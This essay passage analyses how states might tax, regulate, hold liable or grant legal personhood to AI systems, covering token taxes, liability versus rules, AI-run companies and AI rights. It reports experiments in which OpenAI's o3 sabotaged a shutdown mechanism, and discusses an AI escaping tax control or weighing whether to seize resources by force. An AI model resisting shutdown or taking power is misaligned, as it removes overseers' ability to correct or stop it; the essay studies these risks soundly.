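The AI in Korinek and Lockwood's model pays whatever tax the state sets, forever. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, distinguishes between AI that humans still control and AI that they don't. He sees little difficulty with taxing capital in the first case. Output would be so abundant that discouraging some investment would hardly matter, and most countries already tax capital despite economists' objections. He thinks they do so partly because taxing owners makes the economic system seem legitimate, which would matter even more if a few owners had gained enormously.

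Weinzierl asks why the AI would "allow" humans to tax it if they are not in charge, and suspects that taxation would then mean very little. This is a serious problem for using the tax as a means of control, because the tax works only while people can force the AI to pay, for example by cutting off its electricity or seizing its data centers.

The AI could also move from the first case to the second as it grew, which would change the best rate. In the example above, a 4% tax takes 18 years to raise as much in total as the 16.7% tax. If the AI stopped paying after 15 years, people would have received $2.3 trillion under the 4% tax and $3 trillion under the 16.7% tax.

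The model can include this risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the state permanently loses the power to collect, after which people live on something the tax doesn't affect. Future revenue is then less certain, so β effectively falls from 0.96 to 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912, and the best tax rises to 8.8%. If the yearly chance were about 13%, the best tax would be 16.7%, and people would want to stop the AI's growth even if they cared only about their own consumption. The rate should be even higher if a larger AI is harder to tax, because slower growth would then protect the state's ability to collect.

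Nobody can estimate this chance with any confidence. But the calculation suggests that the 4% result depends heavily on the assumption that the state never loses control, which is in question when people propose the tax as a safeguard.

### A state that lives on AI revenue

In the model, the state passes all the tax revenue on to people, who have no other income. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a real state would do this, even if it kept control and collected the tax.

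States have long depended on their citizens for work, taxes and military service. A government that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. A government that could tax AI firms and use AI in its police and army would need citizens much less. It could still hold elections, but it would risk less by ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistributing the AI's income might make this worse, because the state gains influence over people who live on its payments, and they no longer have economic influence over it.

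States that live on AI revenue are usually compared to oil states, whose governments can live on oil money instead of taxing their people. Irwin and colleagues make this comparison in their case for a token tax, which they want legislatures to pass before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. They exaggerate when they write that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries are fairly rich, and their citizens lack a say in government more than they lack money. A state that lived on AI revenue might similarly pay people well and still ignore their votes.

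Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to harm democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the result depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, authoritarian countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often when only the larger producers were counted.

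Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced better terms, and rulers could use the profits to cut taxes and reward supporters. This is a problem for anyone who wants to tax AI capital heavily, since the tax would move profits from companies to governments in much the same way. But leaving the profits with the companies wouldn't give ordinary people more power either.

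The comparison with oil may overstate or understate AI's threat to democracy. Andersen and Ross studied whether authoritarian countries become democratic, which provides little evidence about whether democracies survive. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and AI, unlike oil, might do the work of police officers and soldiers. It could therefore leave citizens with less influence than oil ever did.

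### Whether people guard money they didn't earn

Experiments have tested one claim in this argument, that people watch a government more closely when it spends their taxes. In Lucy Martin's laboratory games in Uganda, taking the money from participants as a tax made them 12% more willing to punish a leader who misused it. The effect was 30% in the group with the most experience of paying taxes. Taxation seems to have this effect because people dislike losing money they already have more than missing out on a gain.

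*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019) reports experiments on representative samples of Ghanaians and Ugandans, in which taxes did not produce stronger demands for accountability than oil or aid revenue. One explanation is that people there feel they own all public money, wherever it comes from. *Owning It* (De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2022) tested this feeling in the same two countries and found that strengthening it raised people's demands on the government. If this explanation is right, a state could fund itself from AI revenue and still face demanding citizens, provided they regarded the revenue as theirs.

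A later experiment in Peru is less encouraging. Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Public Resources and Accountability*, told villagers that their local budget came either from taxes or from mining fees, and tried to strengthen their feeling of owning that money. The feeling grew only slightly, and only among villagers told about taxes. Villagers who felt more ownership said they were more willing to monitor the local government, but they were no more likely to take part in politics or punish officials. The feeling grew only among people who reported paying at least two kinds of tax, which is a bad sign for a future in which most people pay none.

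Alvarado and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in Indonesia by Laura Paler that points to a cheap partial remedy. People who thought the budget came from taxes were more willing to monitor it than people who thought it was a windfall, but the difference disappeared once both groups had information about how the government spent the money. Publishing what AI firms pay and where the money goes might therefore encourage some of the monitoring that paying taxes encourages now. However, all of these experiments measured short-term reactions, and none could test what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' labor.

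### Giving people a share

Public ownership could strengthen people's claim on AI income. Korinek and Lockwood see shares in AI companies as a form of insurance, because the shares pay little if AI disappoints and a lot if it transforms the economy. A government that bought them early would have a source of income before the second stage began. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of government stakes in companies overlook how these stakes benefit civic life.

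If a state fund holds the shares, as in Sanders's plan, the government still receives the money first and can decide to keep it. This happened in Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018 voters elected a governor who promised to restore the full payment. They clearly regarded the money as theirs even though they paid no state income tax, but they had no legal right to it and could respond only because their votes still counted.

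Korinek and Lockwood also discuss universal basic capital, which would give people their own shares in AI companies. A shareholder doesn't have to wait for the government to pay, and can sue if a company withholds a dividend it has declared. But people can sell shares. In the early 1990s, Russia gave almost every citizen a privatization voucher. Many sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A legislature could prevent this by letting people receive the dividends and vote the shares but not sell them.

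AI companies might welcome the state as an owner for reasons that have little to do with control. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A public dividend could insure them against regulation, since voters would lose money whenever a safety rule made the companies less profitable.

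## Relying on liability and direct regulation instead

A state could use taxes only to raise money and control AI through liability and regulation. Courts can make people pay for the harm their agents do, and regulators can forbid dangerous conduct or require safeguards. The strongest argument for this approach is that tax officials know about money, while controlling an agent requires knowing what it does. If an agent mistranslates a contract, a court can examine the contract and award damages to the customer who lost money, whereas a harm tax goes to the treasury. A regulator can ban an act, but a tax lets anyone who can afford it carry on. Judges also have less financial incentive than a treasury to protect the AI industry, because their budgets don't grow with its profits.

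### A standard of care for software without intentions

Legal responsibility often depends on what somebody intended. In the US, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Nobody can show this of a program that has no intentions, so a company might escape liability by using AI for work its staff used to do. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two ways to prevent this. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could disregard intention and ask whether the people who designed, trained and deployed the program took reasonable care.

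Employers generally have to pay for the harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer knew nothing about it. Ayres and Balkin would treat people who use AI agents in the same way. The translation company couldn't escape a contract by pleading that nobody there knew what the agent had agreed to, and it could be liable for supervising the agent badly. A company that hosts an agent for others could also be liable if it should have foreseen the danger. Replacing a human with an AI would not lower the standard, so a financial adviser would owe clients the same high level of care if an AI chose the investments.

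Ayres and Balkin argue that the law should be stricter with AI than with human speakers. They say the law tolerates some false statements because people who fear lawsuits may stop saying things that are true and useful, whereas an AI program has no such fear and no political liberty to protect. Its developer may well fear lawsuits, though, and could make the model refuse to discuss public figures at all. Ayres and Balkin point out that the law doesn't protect malicious falsehoods merely because listeners might want to hear them. But this only partly answers the worry about developers, because a standard of reasonable care also covers careless falsehoods.

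They apply the standard to a chatbot that invents crimes when someone asks about a person's record. They compare the chatbot to a defective product, not to a careless journalist. The developer would have to choose training material carefully, filter and test the model, and keep updating it. A warning to users wouldn't excuse a bad design. A user who published the chatbot's answer without checking it could also be liable.

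If courts can do all this, AI personhood has less to offer, as *The Phantom Agent* also concludes.

### Whether lawsuits are too slow

Avi-Yonah and colleagues agree with Ayres and Balkin that regulation has to change how humans behave, but they think lawsuits, which deal with one case at a time, are too slow and expensive to do it. The New York Times can afford to sue OpenAI, but most newspapers can't, and people defamed by a chatbot usually have even less money. Google's dispute with authors over scanning their books lasted a decade, and by the time Google won in 2015, it dominated the market. Avi-Yonah and colleagues also find it hard to imagine class actions, in which many victims sue together, because each victim's injury is different.

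Class actions can work for copyright claims against AI companies. In August 2024, authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated copies of books, and about a year later the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. The case suited a class action because Anthropic had done much the same thing with every book. US law also sets damages for copyright infringement, up to $150,000 per work if the infringement is willful, so the authors didn't have to prove what each of them had lost.

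Defamation fits their argument better. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in June 2023 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights organization. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI nearly two years later. The journalist hadn't believed the answer, Walters had lost no money, and he couldn't show that OpenAI had been careless. This was probably the right result, but someone who had lost $500 would be unlikely to spend two years in court to recover it.

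The objection is sound for small losses but much weaker for large ones. A customer who loses $2 million over a mistranslated contract has a strong reason to sue. A harm tax might also be slow, because owners could challenge their scores in court.

Regulators can also make lawsuits more predictable. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts' mistakes discourage firms from starting useful businesses. They suggest that regulators set safety standards in advance, with smaller penalties, or in some situations none, for firms that comply. The translation company would then know, before a customer sued, which checks it had to do. But a badly chosen standard would protect a firm whose agent was still dangerous.

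Avi-Yonah doubts that such rules can work for AI, telling Michigan Law that it is advancing too fast for the government to keep up. That pace is a problem for detailed rules about particular models, but also for his harm index, since somebody would have to devise new measures whenever people found new uses for AI.

### When a price works better than a limit

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman pointed out that a fully informed state could get the same result from a tax or a rule. It could set the tax at which firms would choose the right amount of safety, or it could order that amount. The two differ only when the state must decide before it knows what safety will cost, so economists compare them under that uncertainty.

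Suppose each flawed translation does $70 of damage. The company expects the first one to cost about $20 to prevent, and each further one 20 cents more. Depending on how well its checking software works, all these costs could be $20 higher or $20 lower. At the expected costs, it is best to prevent 250 a year. If a regulator orders the company to prevent 250, it prevents that many whether checking is cheap or expensive. If the state instead charges $70 per flawed document, the company prevents 350 when checking is cheap and 150 when it is expensive. These are the best numbers in each case, because the company stops when preventing one more would cost more than the $70 of damage it would avoid. Counting both damage and prevention costs, the charge is $1,000 a year better than the order.

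Now suppose that safety matters more the less of it there is. The 250th unit is still worth $70, but each unit is worth 60 cents more than the next. The charge still produces 350 or 150 units, but falling to 150 is now much more harmful, and the charge does $2,000 *worse* than the order. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price covers both cases:

Δ = σ² × (*C″* + *B″*) / (2 × *C″*²).

σ² is the variance of the cost, 20² = 400. *C″* is how fast the cost of an extra unit rises (0.2), and *B″* is how fast its benefit changes (0 in the first case and −0.6 in the second). The price is better when the cost of an extra unit changes faster than its benefit.

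Weitzman illustrates the case for orders with an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. If the government offers a price per flight and too few planes turn up, the rescue fails. The same reasoning applies to keeping unreliable agents away from the controls of a power grid, because officials who set a charge for access would not know how many firms would pay it.

A steeply rising charge would work more like a limit, but to design one, officials would need to know where the danger begins, just as they would to set a limit.

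Limits can also be easier to enforce. Weitzman notes that it is hard to measure the pollution seeping from an open-pit mine but fairly easy to require a particular technology. An inspector could likewise check whether an agent needs human approval for payments above $10,000 without measuring all the harm the agent does.

Prices have an advantage when the cost of improving safety differs between firms, because firms that can do it cheaply do more of it. This advantage may be smaller in AI than in most industries, because many agents run on models from the same few developers, so the costs of making them safer will tend to rise and fall together.

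### When rules work better than lawsuits

A court can award any sum, but a firm can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, builds this into a simple model. A firm spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) that it will cause harm *h*. The best level of care minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. A firm that worries only about lawsuits minimizes

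*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *q* is the chance that the victim sues and *y* is what the firm owns. Suppose a mistake by the translation agent could cost a client $2 million, half of such clients would sue, and the company owns $100,000. It will then take only as much care as if the harm were 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000, which is 2.5% of the real figure. A rule that makes the company check every contract doesn't depend on its wealth or on whether clients sue, though somebody does have to enforce it.

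Rules are worse at dealing with differences between firms. A regulator who can't tell which firms are risky has to set one standard for all. A standard that suits the average translation agency will be too strict for one that translates menus and too lax for one that translates medical records. Shavell finds that the best policy is often a moderate standard combined with liability, which gives the riskiest firms a reason to take more care than the standard requires. If lawsuits are too rare or firms too poor to pay damages, liability adds nothing and the regulator should set the standard as if there were no lawsuits.

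The regulator may also know something that firms don't, in which case a rule can correct firms that underestimate the danger. With AI, who knows more depends on the firm. A government institute that tests models probably knows more about how they fail than the founder of a small translation business does, which favors rules for the founder. A large developer probably knows more than the government about its own unreleased models and can pay much larger damages, which makes liability more useful against the developer.

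Shavell notes in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) that liability can also save administrative costs, because courts act only after somebody suffers harm, while inspectors have to visit safe firms as well as dangerous ones. He argues that societies have mostly chosen sensibly by leaving ordinary accidents largely to the courts and directly regulating serious dangers to health and the environment.

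### Small errors, catastrophes and ownerless agents

These tests give different answers for different harms.

| Test | Frequent small errors | Rare catastrophe | Harm by an ownerless AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can whoever is responsible pay? | Usually | Rarely, unless it is a very large company | Only if someone can seize the AI's money |
| Would victims sue? | Rarely, because each loses little | Yes | They have nobody to sue |
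| Who knows most about the risk? | The firm | A developer or government tester | Perhaps nobody |
| Does slightly less safety do much more damage? | No | Often | It depends on what the AI can do |
| Best tool | A charge per error | A safety rule | Rules for hosts, banks and payment services |

A yearly tax on profit does almost nothing to prevent a rare catastrophe. Suppose the translation agent has access to its clients' computer systems and, each year, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year. A safeguard that costs $20,000 a year would remove the risk, so the company ought to buy it.

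As with the confidentiality check, a flat profit tax gives the company no reason to buy the safeguard. A harm index with rates from 10% to 30% could raise the tax on a $100,000 profit by at most $20,000. If the scorers count only harm that has already happened, the company expects to pay that once in a thousand years, or $20 a year on average. It would probably pay even less, since a firm that has just caused a catastrophe is unlikely to make a profit. Lawsuits aren't much better, because a company with $100,000 to lose expects to lose $100 a year on average. A rule requiring the safeguard works from the first year if officials know which safeguard to require.

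Even if the scorers tried to estimate the danger in advance, the largest possible tax increase would be only 2% of the expected harm and would barely cover the cost of the safeguard. A charge of the full $1 million, waived for firms that install the safeguard, would persuade the company to install it, but officials who knew enough to set that charge could simply require the safeguard.

Raising liability limits can also have side effects. In 1990, when the US Congress was about to effectively remove the caps on damages for oil spills, Shell and other companies said they would send less oil to the US in tankers they owned or managed. Other companies' ships could then carry the oil, and their owners might be less able to pay for a spill.

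All three tools lose their usual target when an AI has no owner. Shruti Rajagopalan argues in an abstract on Marginal Revolution that the law should therefore focus on how to enforce its rules instead of on an AI's legal status. The realistic targets are the businesses an ownerless agent depends on. The host liability that Ayres and Balkin propose would give cloud companies a reason to suspend dangerous agents, but it wouldn't reach an agent that runs on its own hardware.

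### What taxes on harm have achieved elsewhere

Weitzman's and Shavell's results come from models, and the evidence from real taxes is narrower. According to *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*, governments have used taxes on harm mainly against pollution.

Carbon pricing is the best-studied case. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 schemes. Each study compared emissions under a scheme with an estimate of what they would have been without it. At least 17 of the schemes reduced emissions, by 5% to 21%. Correcting for the tendency to publish more striking results lowers the range to 4% to 15%. These effects are substantial given that most of the prices were low. However, many of the schemes were markets in emission permits, which also limit total emissions.

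The harm that AI does is harder to price than carbon emissions because it has no unit comparable to a ton of carbon dioxide. Carbon is unusually easy to price because a ton does the same damage whoever emits it, and officials can calculate most emissions from the fuel a company burns.

A tax works less well when the thing taxed is more loosely linked to the harm, as gasoline is to local air pollution. Burning a gallon in an old car can cause many times more of this pollution than burning it in a new one, but the tax is the same. *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2018) used emissions and mileage records from California's smog checks to estimate how drivers respond to fuel prices. It calculated that even the best single gasoline tax rate would remove less than a third of the economic loss from this pollution that an ideal tax on each car's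 emissions would remove.

A token tax is like a gasoline tax but would probably do worse, because the harm an agent does per token varies far more than the pollution a car emits per gallon. A harm index could do better than a token tax, but only if its scores were accurate.

### Where a tax adds something

A state can combine a tax with liability. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, concludes that injurers should pay in full whenever someone sues, and that the tax should cover only the harm that nobody sues over. He prefers liability because a court needs to measure only the harm that has happened, while a tax official has to predict it and can't take account of everything that affects it.

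If the translation company's mistakes do $20,000 of harm a year and customers recover 30% of it by suing, the company pays $6,000 in damages and the tax should be the remaining $14,000. The company then bears the whole cost of its mistakes and won't take on work that does more harm than good.

Such a tax may still fail to make the company more careful, because in Shavell's model it depends on how much business a firm does, not on what precautions it takes. Suppose checks costing $5,000 would halve the harm, preventing $10,000 of it. They would save the company $3,000 in damages and nothing in tax, so it wouldn't buy them. If officials could count the mistakes and tax those that nobody sued over, the checks would also save $7,000 in tax, and the company would buy them.

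A tax is most useful for harm that many people suffer in small amounts and that officials can count and trace to a firm. For example, an AI customer-service agent might wrongly refuse $5 refunds to 100,000 people. They would lose $500,000 in total, but hardly any of them would sue. An auditor could estimate the number of wrongful refusals from a sample of past conversations. A regulator could fine the company instead, but would usually have to show that the company had broken a rule. A tax could apply even if the company had been reasonably careful, which would give it a reason to keep improving the agent.

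Ordinary liability doesn't work in some of the most annoying cases because the harm can't be traced to each agent. If thousands of agents flood a website with fake reviews, officials may be able to estimate the total damage but not each agent's share. Cooter and Porat, in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, point out that ordinary liability and taxes on harm both fail when nobody can prove how much harm each person caused. Their solution for polluting factories is to set a target for the whole group and make every factory liable for all the harm above it. Each factory then has a strong reason to help meet the target, and if the group succeeds, nobody pays anything. Officials don't have to monitor each factory's emissions, but they must know which factories are in the group. For AI agents, they would need a list of the agents and their owners.

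## Can an AI be identified as one taxpayer?

To list AI agents and their owners, officials have to decide what counts as one agent. This question has rarely come up in tax law because each human has one body, but the number of running copies of an AI can change from day to day. Even if officials can count an AI, it can't owe tax unless the law allows it, or a legal entity set up around it, to owe debts.

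### What to count

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers. Servers that load the file can run many copies of the model at once, each with its own job, instructions and documents. For example, forty copies might translate forty contracts in parallel. They may share a memory, such as a file of each client's preferred terms that every copy can read and change. An agent can also create sub-agents by writing instructions for more copies, or for a cheaper model from another developer, and collecting the results. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, can direct up to 100 sub-agents, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026).

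They illustrate the problem with an invented story set in 2030. Somebody asks Claude to speed up their home internet. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which consult GPT models, a group of small Qwen models and an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these agents routed the connection through a defense contractor's network. The Qwen copies have since shut down, and nobody will admit to running the agent that approved the route.

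The unit that owes tax could be defined in at least four ways. The translation business, which makes a $100,000 profit on 10,000 documents a year, illustrates how they differ.

| Unit | Taxpayers in the translation business | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One, shared with every other business that uses the model | The firm's profit gets mixed up with its competitors', and the taxpayer changes if the firm switches models |
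| Running copy | 10,000, if each document gets a new copy | Each copy earns $10 and stops running long before a return is due |
| Account with a bank or cloud host | As many as the firm opens | Several agents can share an account, and one agent can use several |
| Company | One | The founder can register more |

The company is the most workable unit to tax because it owns the money and already has a taxpayer number. Companies and AIs don't match one to one, since a company may use dozens of agents and an agent may run several companies. This doesn't matter for an ordinary profit tax, which depends on who receives the money, not which copy of an AI did the work.

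### Ten companies and no tax

Companies are easy to count but also easy to multiply. Suppose each taxpayer's first $10,000 of profit were exempt and the rest taxed at 21%. If the founder divided the business equally among *n* companies, the total tax would be

0.21 × ($100,000 − *n* × $10,000).

If the same agent did the same translations, one company would owe $18,900, five would owe $10,500 in total, and ten would owe nothing.

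Arbel and colleagues think AI systems are unlikely to multiply companies like this, because registering and funding each one costs money and splitting a business makes it harder to run. They point out that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T doesn't get a $10,000 exemption for each subsidiary. In this example, every extra company saves $2,100 a year, while the annual tax on an AI company under Delaware's draft bill is only $1,000. Nine extra companies would cost $9,000 and save $18,900, and an agent could do the additional bookkeeping cheaply.

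American firms have split up for this reason before. In the late 1960s, each corporation's first $25,000 of profit was exempt from a 26% surtax. The exemption saved a corporation up to $6,500 a year, so some retail chains put every store in its own company. In 1969 Congress began to phase out the extra exemptions by making companies under common control share one. Under the same rule, the founder's ten companies would get $1,000 of exemption each, and together they would again owe $18,900.

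A common-control rule works only if officials can find out who controls each company. If the ten companies had no owners, officials would have to determine whether the same AI ran them all. The companies' use of the same model would prove little, since competitors may use it too. Shared memory, passwords or bank accounts would be better evidence.

A flat tax with no exemption avoids the problem, because ten companies that each make $10,000 of profit owe $21,000 in total, the same as one company that makes $100,000. The harm-adjusted tax that Avi-Yonah and colleagues propose is more vulnerable, because its rate depends on each taxpayer's score. With the illustrative rates used earlier, the business owes $22,000 when 600 of its 10,000 documents are flawed. Suppose the founder moves 1,000 difficult documents, 500 of them flawed, into a second company that makes no profit. The first company keeps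 the $100,000 profit and 9,000 easy documents, 100 of them flawed. Its error rate is 1.1%, so it is taxed at 12.2% and owes about $12,200. The second company has the worst possible score but owes nothing, because it has no profit to tax. The total tax falls by almost half, although clients receive as many bad translations as before.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues would make the company the unit and redesign it for AI. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AI systems run.

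To form an A-corp, the translation business's founder would register it, disclose who owns it and receive a unique number. A sale to a new owner would take effect only once it was on the public record, as with land. The founder would then give a managing agent a private digital key. The register would hold a matching public key, which anyone could use to check a signature but not to forge one. The manager could issue limited permissions, for example allowing one copy to quote prices up to $500 and another only to read documents. A bank's computer could check each permission against the register almost instantly. Anything signed with a valid key or permission would be the A-corp's act, and the A-corp couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming a sub-agent.

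An A-corp could remain the same company while the AI running it changed completely, just as an ordinary company survives the replacement of all its staff. The founder might replace Claude with a GPT model in March and delete the old shared memory in June. By December, no copy from January would still be running. The A-corp would still have the same number, bank account and contracts, and it would owe tax on the whole year's profit.

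For an ordinary profit tax, this adds little beyond a more reliable signature. The translation company already has an owner and a taxpayer number, and its bill is still $21,000. Arbel and colleagues are more ambitious. They distinguish "thin identity", which traces an AI's acts to a human, from "thick identity", which sorts AI systems into units with stable goals so that penalties can influence the AI itself. They think the law will need both because people can't foresee or check everything their agents do.

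Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't stop her. If the twins want the same thing and don't mind which of them gets it, Anna may even confess to protect Betty. A penalty works only if it reaches everyone who shares the goal. The same is true of a harm tax that is meant to make an AI change its conduct, but a tax aimed at the founder doesn't have to meet this condition.

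Nobody can yet read an AI's goals reliably from its internal numbers, and tests of behavior are hard to interpret. In experiments by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt warned that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models may treat copies as extensions of themselves. But o3 resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself", so it is doubtful that the tests found a stable goal.

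The A-corp is meant to make it unnecessary to examine the AI systems inside it. An AI needs computing power to act, and the A-corp's money pays for it. A manager with the key therefore has a reason to give wide powers only to AI systems that share its goals. If it chooses badly, those systems may spend the money on other goals and the A-corp may go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive to behave like single agents and respond to fines and damages.

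This is plausible inside one A-corp, but goals can extend across several. If ten identical copies run ten translation companies and care only that the documents get translated, a fine that bankrupts one company just sends its customers to the other nine. This is the twins' problem again, with companies in place of agents. Competition also removes firms that lose money, and those aren't necessarily the ones that do harm. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the human owner could withdraw everything as dividends, which would leave the AI with nothing to protect.

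### The argument for AI personhood

In an A-corp, the company is the legal person and the AI systems inside it are not. Other proposals would give legal standing to an AI itself, or to a company with no humans behind it. Avi-Yonah and colleagues want this for tax, but the argument is more general:

1. Legal personhood is a practical tool, and the law already gives it to companies, which have no minds.
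2. It would make an AI answerable, because someone could tax it, fine it or sue it.
3. It need not imply that the AI has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake.

If all three are true, a legislature can decide whether to make an AI a legal person by asking whether it would be useful.

### The comparison with companies

According to Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (2026), Pope Innocent IV is traditionally credited with the idea of a "fictional person", which he used around 1250 to explain how a monastery could have rights. He also held that the monastery's rights differed in kind from a human's because it had no soul.

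The precedent may not extend to an AI with nobody behind it. Alexander, Simon and Pinard explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) that a fictional person organizes legal relationships between people who already exist, such as a company's shareholders and managers. By this reasoning, the translation company is an ordinary fictional person, however much of the work its agent does. A company with no humans in it would be new, so eight centuries of experience with monasteries and corporations are weak evidence that it would be safe.

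Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, object even to some companies with a human owner. They say Delaware's draft would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation. They expect almost any right for AI to lead to more, until AI becomes a "rights monster" that takes power from humans. They would require humans to control AI systems, and want the systems registered and their decisions readable by humans in court.

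The history of corporations gives this worry some support. American corporations gained rights gradually, often from judges, and in 2010 the Supreme Court allowed them to spend unlimited sums on independent election advertising. An AI-run company could presumably claim that right immediately. But legislatures have kept some control over how far corporate rights extend. Companies still can't vote, and states can still dissolve them.

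The most direct reply is that rights could make humans safer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for giving AI systems basic rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. An AI that can get what it wants by trading has less reason to take it by force. Suppose an AI could gain resources worth $1 million through trade, or try to seize $10 million with a 5% chance of success. The attempt is worth $500,000 on average, so an AI that cares only about the average would trade. With a 15% chance of success, the attempt is worth $1.5 million, and the same AI would try to seize the resources.

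Property rights affect both sides of that comparison. They make trading more valuable but also let the AI buy computing and other things that could improve its chances in a conflict. Arbel and colleagues reply that the state could watch wealth held in A-corps and confiscate it, and that other A-corps would help to stop one that turned against the legal order. That seems right while humans and law-abiding AI systems are stronger than the rebel, but the worry is about situations where they aren't. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI rights can be compatible with human power to shut an AI down, if the law balances the two and requires due process. The details would matter a great deal, since an AI that can delay its own shutdown in court gains time it may be able to use.

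### Answerable with what?

If an AI is a legal person, a court can order it to pay, but that order can't be enforced if the AI has no assets. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, whom Brensing quotes in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), say AI personhood would require agents to hold, in their own names, assets that a court could seize.

An AI with assets could have a lot to lose. The translation agent uses about $50,000 of computing a month. If it were a legal person with $50,000 in the bank, a $21,000 tax bill would leave it able to run for less than three weeks without new revenue. If its account were empty and its principal paid for the computing, the same bill would cost it nothing. The penalty would also have no effect if none of the agent's goals depended on running next month.

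A legislature could require a deposit before registering an AI. A $21,000 deposit would cover one year's profit tax but only about 1% of a $2 million claim over a mistranslated contract. Requiring a deposit therefore does more to ensure that an AI's taxes are paid than to ensure compensation for serious harm.

The Argentine government has used the need for assets as an argument for personhood. President Javier Milei wants to allow companies run entirely by AI, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that nobody would be accountable for them, according to OECD's *Harari Warns of Risks in Milei's Proposal to Grant Legal Personhood* (2026). The president's office, Presidencia de la Nación, published a reply arguing that riskier activities make it more important to identify the assets attached to them. A separate legal person does make those assets easier to find but, like any shell company,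 it also protects the other assets of the people behind it.

Companies might also use an AI's personhood to avoid responsibility. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes how Character.AI defended itself when a mother sued it over the death of her fourteen-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbot. The company argued that users had a free-speech right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product-liability law didn't apply because it offered a service. A federal judge in Florida accepted neither argument in May 2025. If the chatbot had been a legal person, the company could also have argued that the chatbot was to blame.

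The reply is that the law can hold both the AI and the human responsible. Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who attacks someone. It would be strange if the victim could sue only Walmart, and Walmart's liability for careless hiring doesn't excuse the employee. This answers the objection in principle, but a legislature would have to write the human's liability into the statute, because a company that can blame an AI with no assets will try to do so.

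A state could also reach an ownerless AI's money without making the AI a legal person. Courts have long allowed cases against property whose owner is absent or unknown. Alexander and colleagues cite *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* from 1828, in which the wine was the defendant without being considered a person. In 2020, American prosecutors brought a similar case against 280 cryptocurrency accounts that they linked to North Korean hackers. A state could seize an untraceable agent's wallet in the same way if it could get hold of the wallet, which legal personhood wouldn't make easier.

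### Legal standing and moral status

The claim that legal standing needn't imply moral status is the easiest of the three to defend. Companies can make contracts, but people don't generally regard dissolving one as murder. The reverse also holds for animals, which most legal systems protect from cruelty without letting them make contracts. Brensing concludes that the two kinds of status are logically independent, and that a state could give an AI legal capacities and later take them away.

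Alexander and colleagues agree that the law has two kinds of person but doubt that the company kind would suit every future AI. The law creates fictional persons such as companies, but it only recognizes humans, whose rights rest on facts about them. They call this recognition "legal identity". A state normally records it with a birth certificate, and under international law it brings rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery. Alexander and colleagues think courts can handle today's AI systems as objects. For some advanced future systems they lean toward legal identity, because treating a humanlike AI as property or as a company could make the law inconsistent.

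The choice would change what a tax authority could do. Delaware's draft bill would cancel an AI company that hasn't paid its annual tax for three years. If the taxpayer had a right to life, a state couldn't end its existence over unpaid tax.

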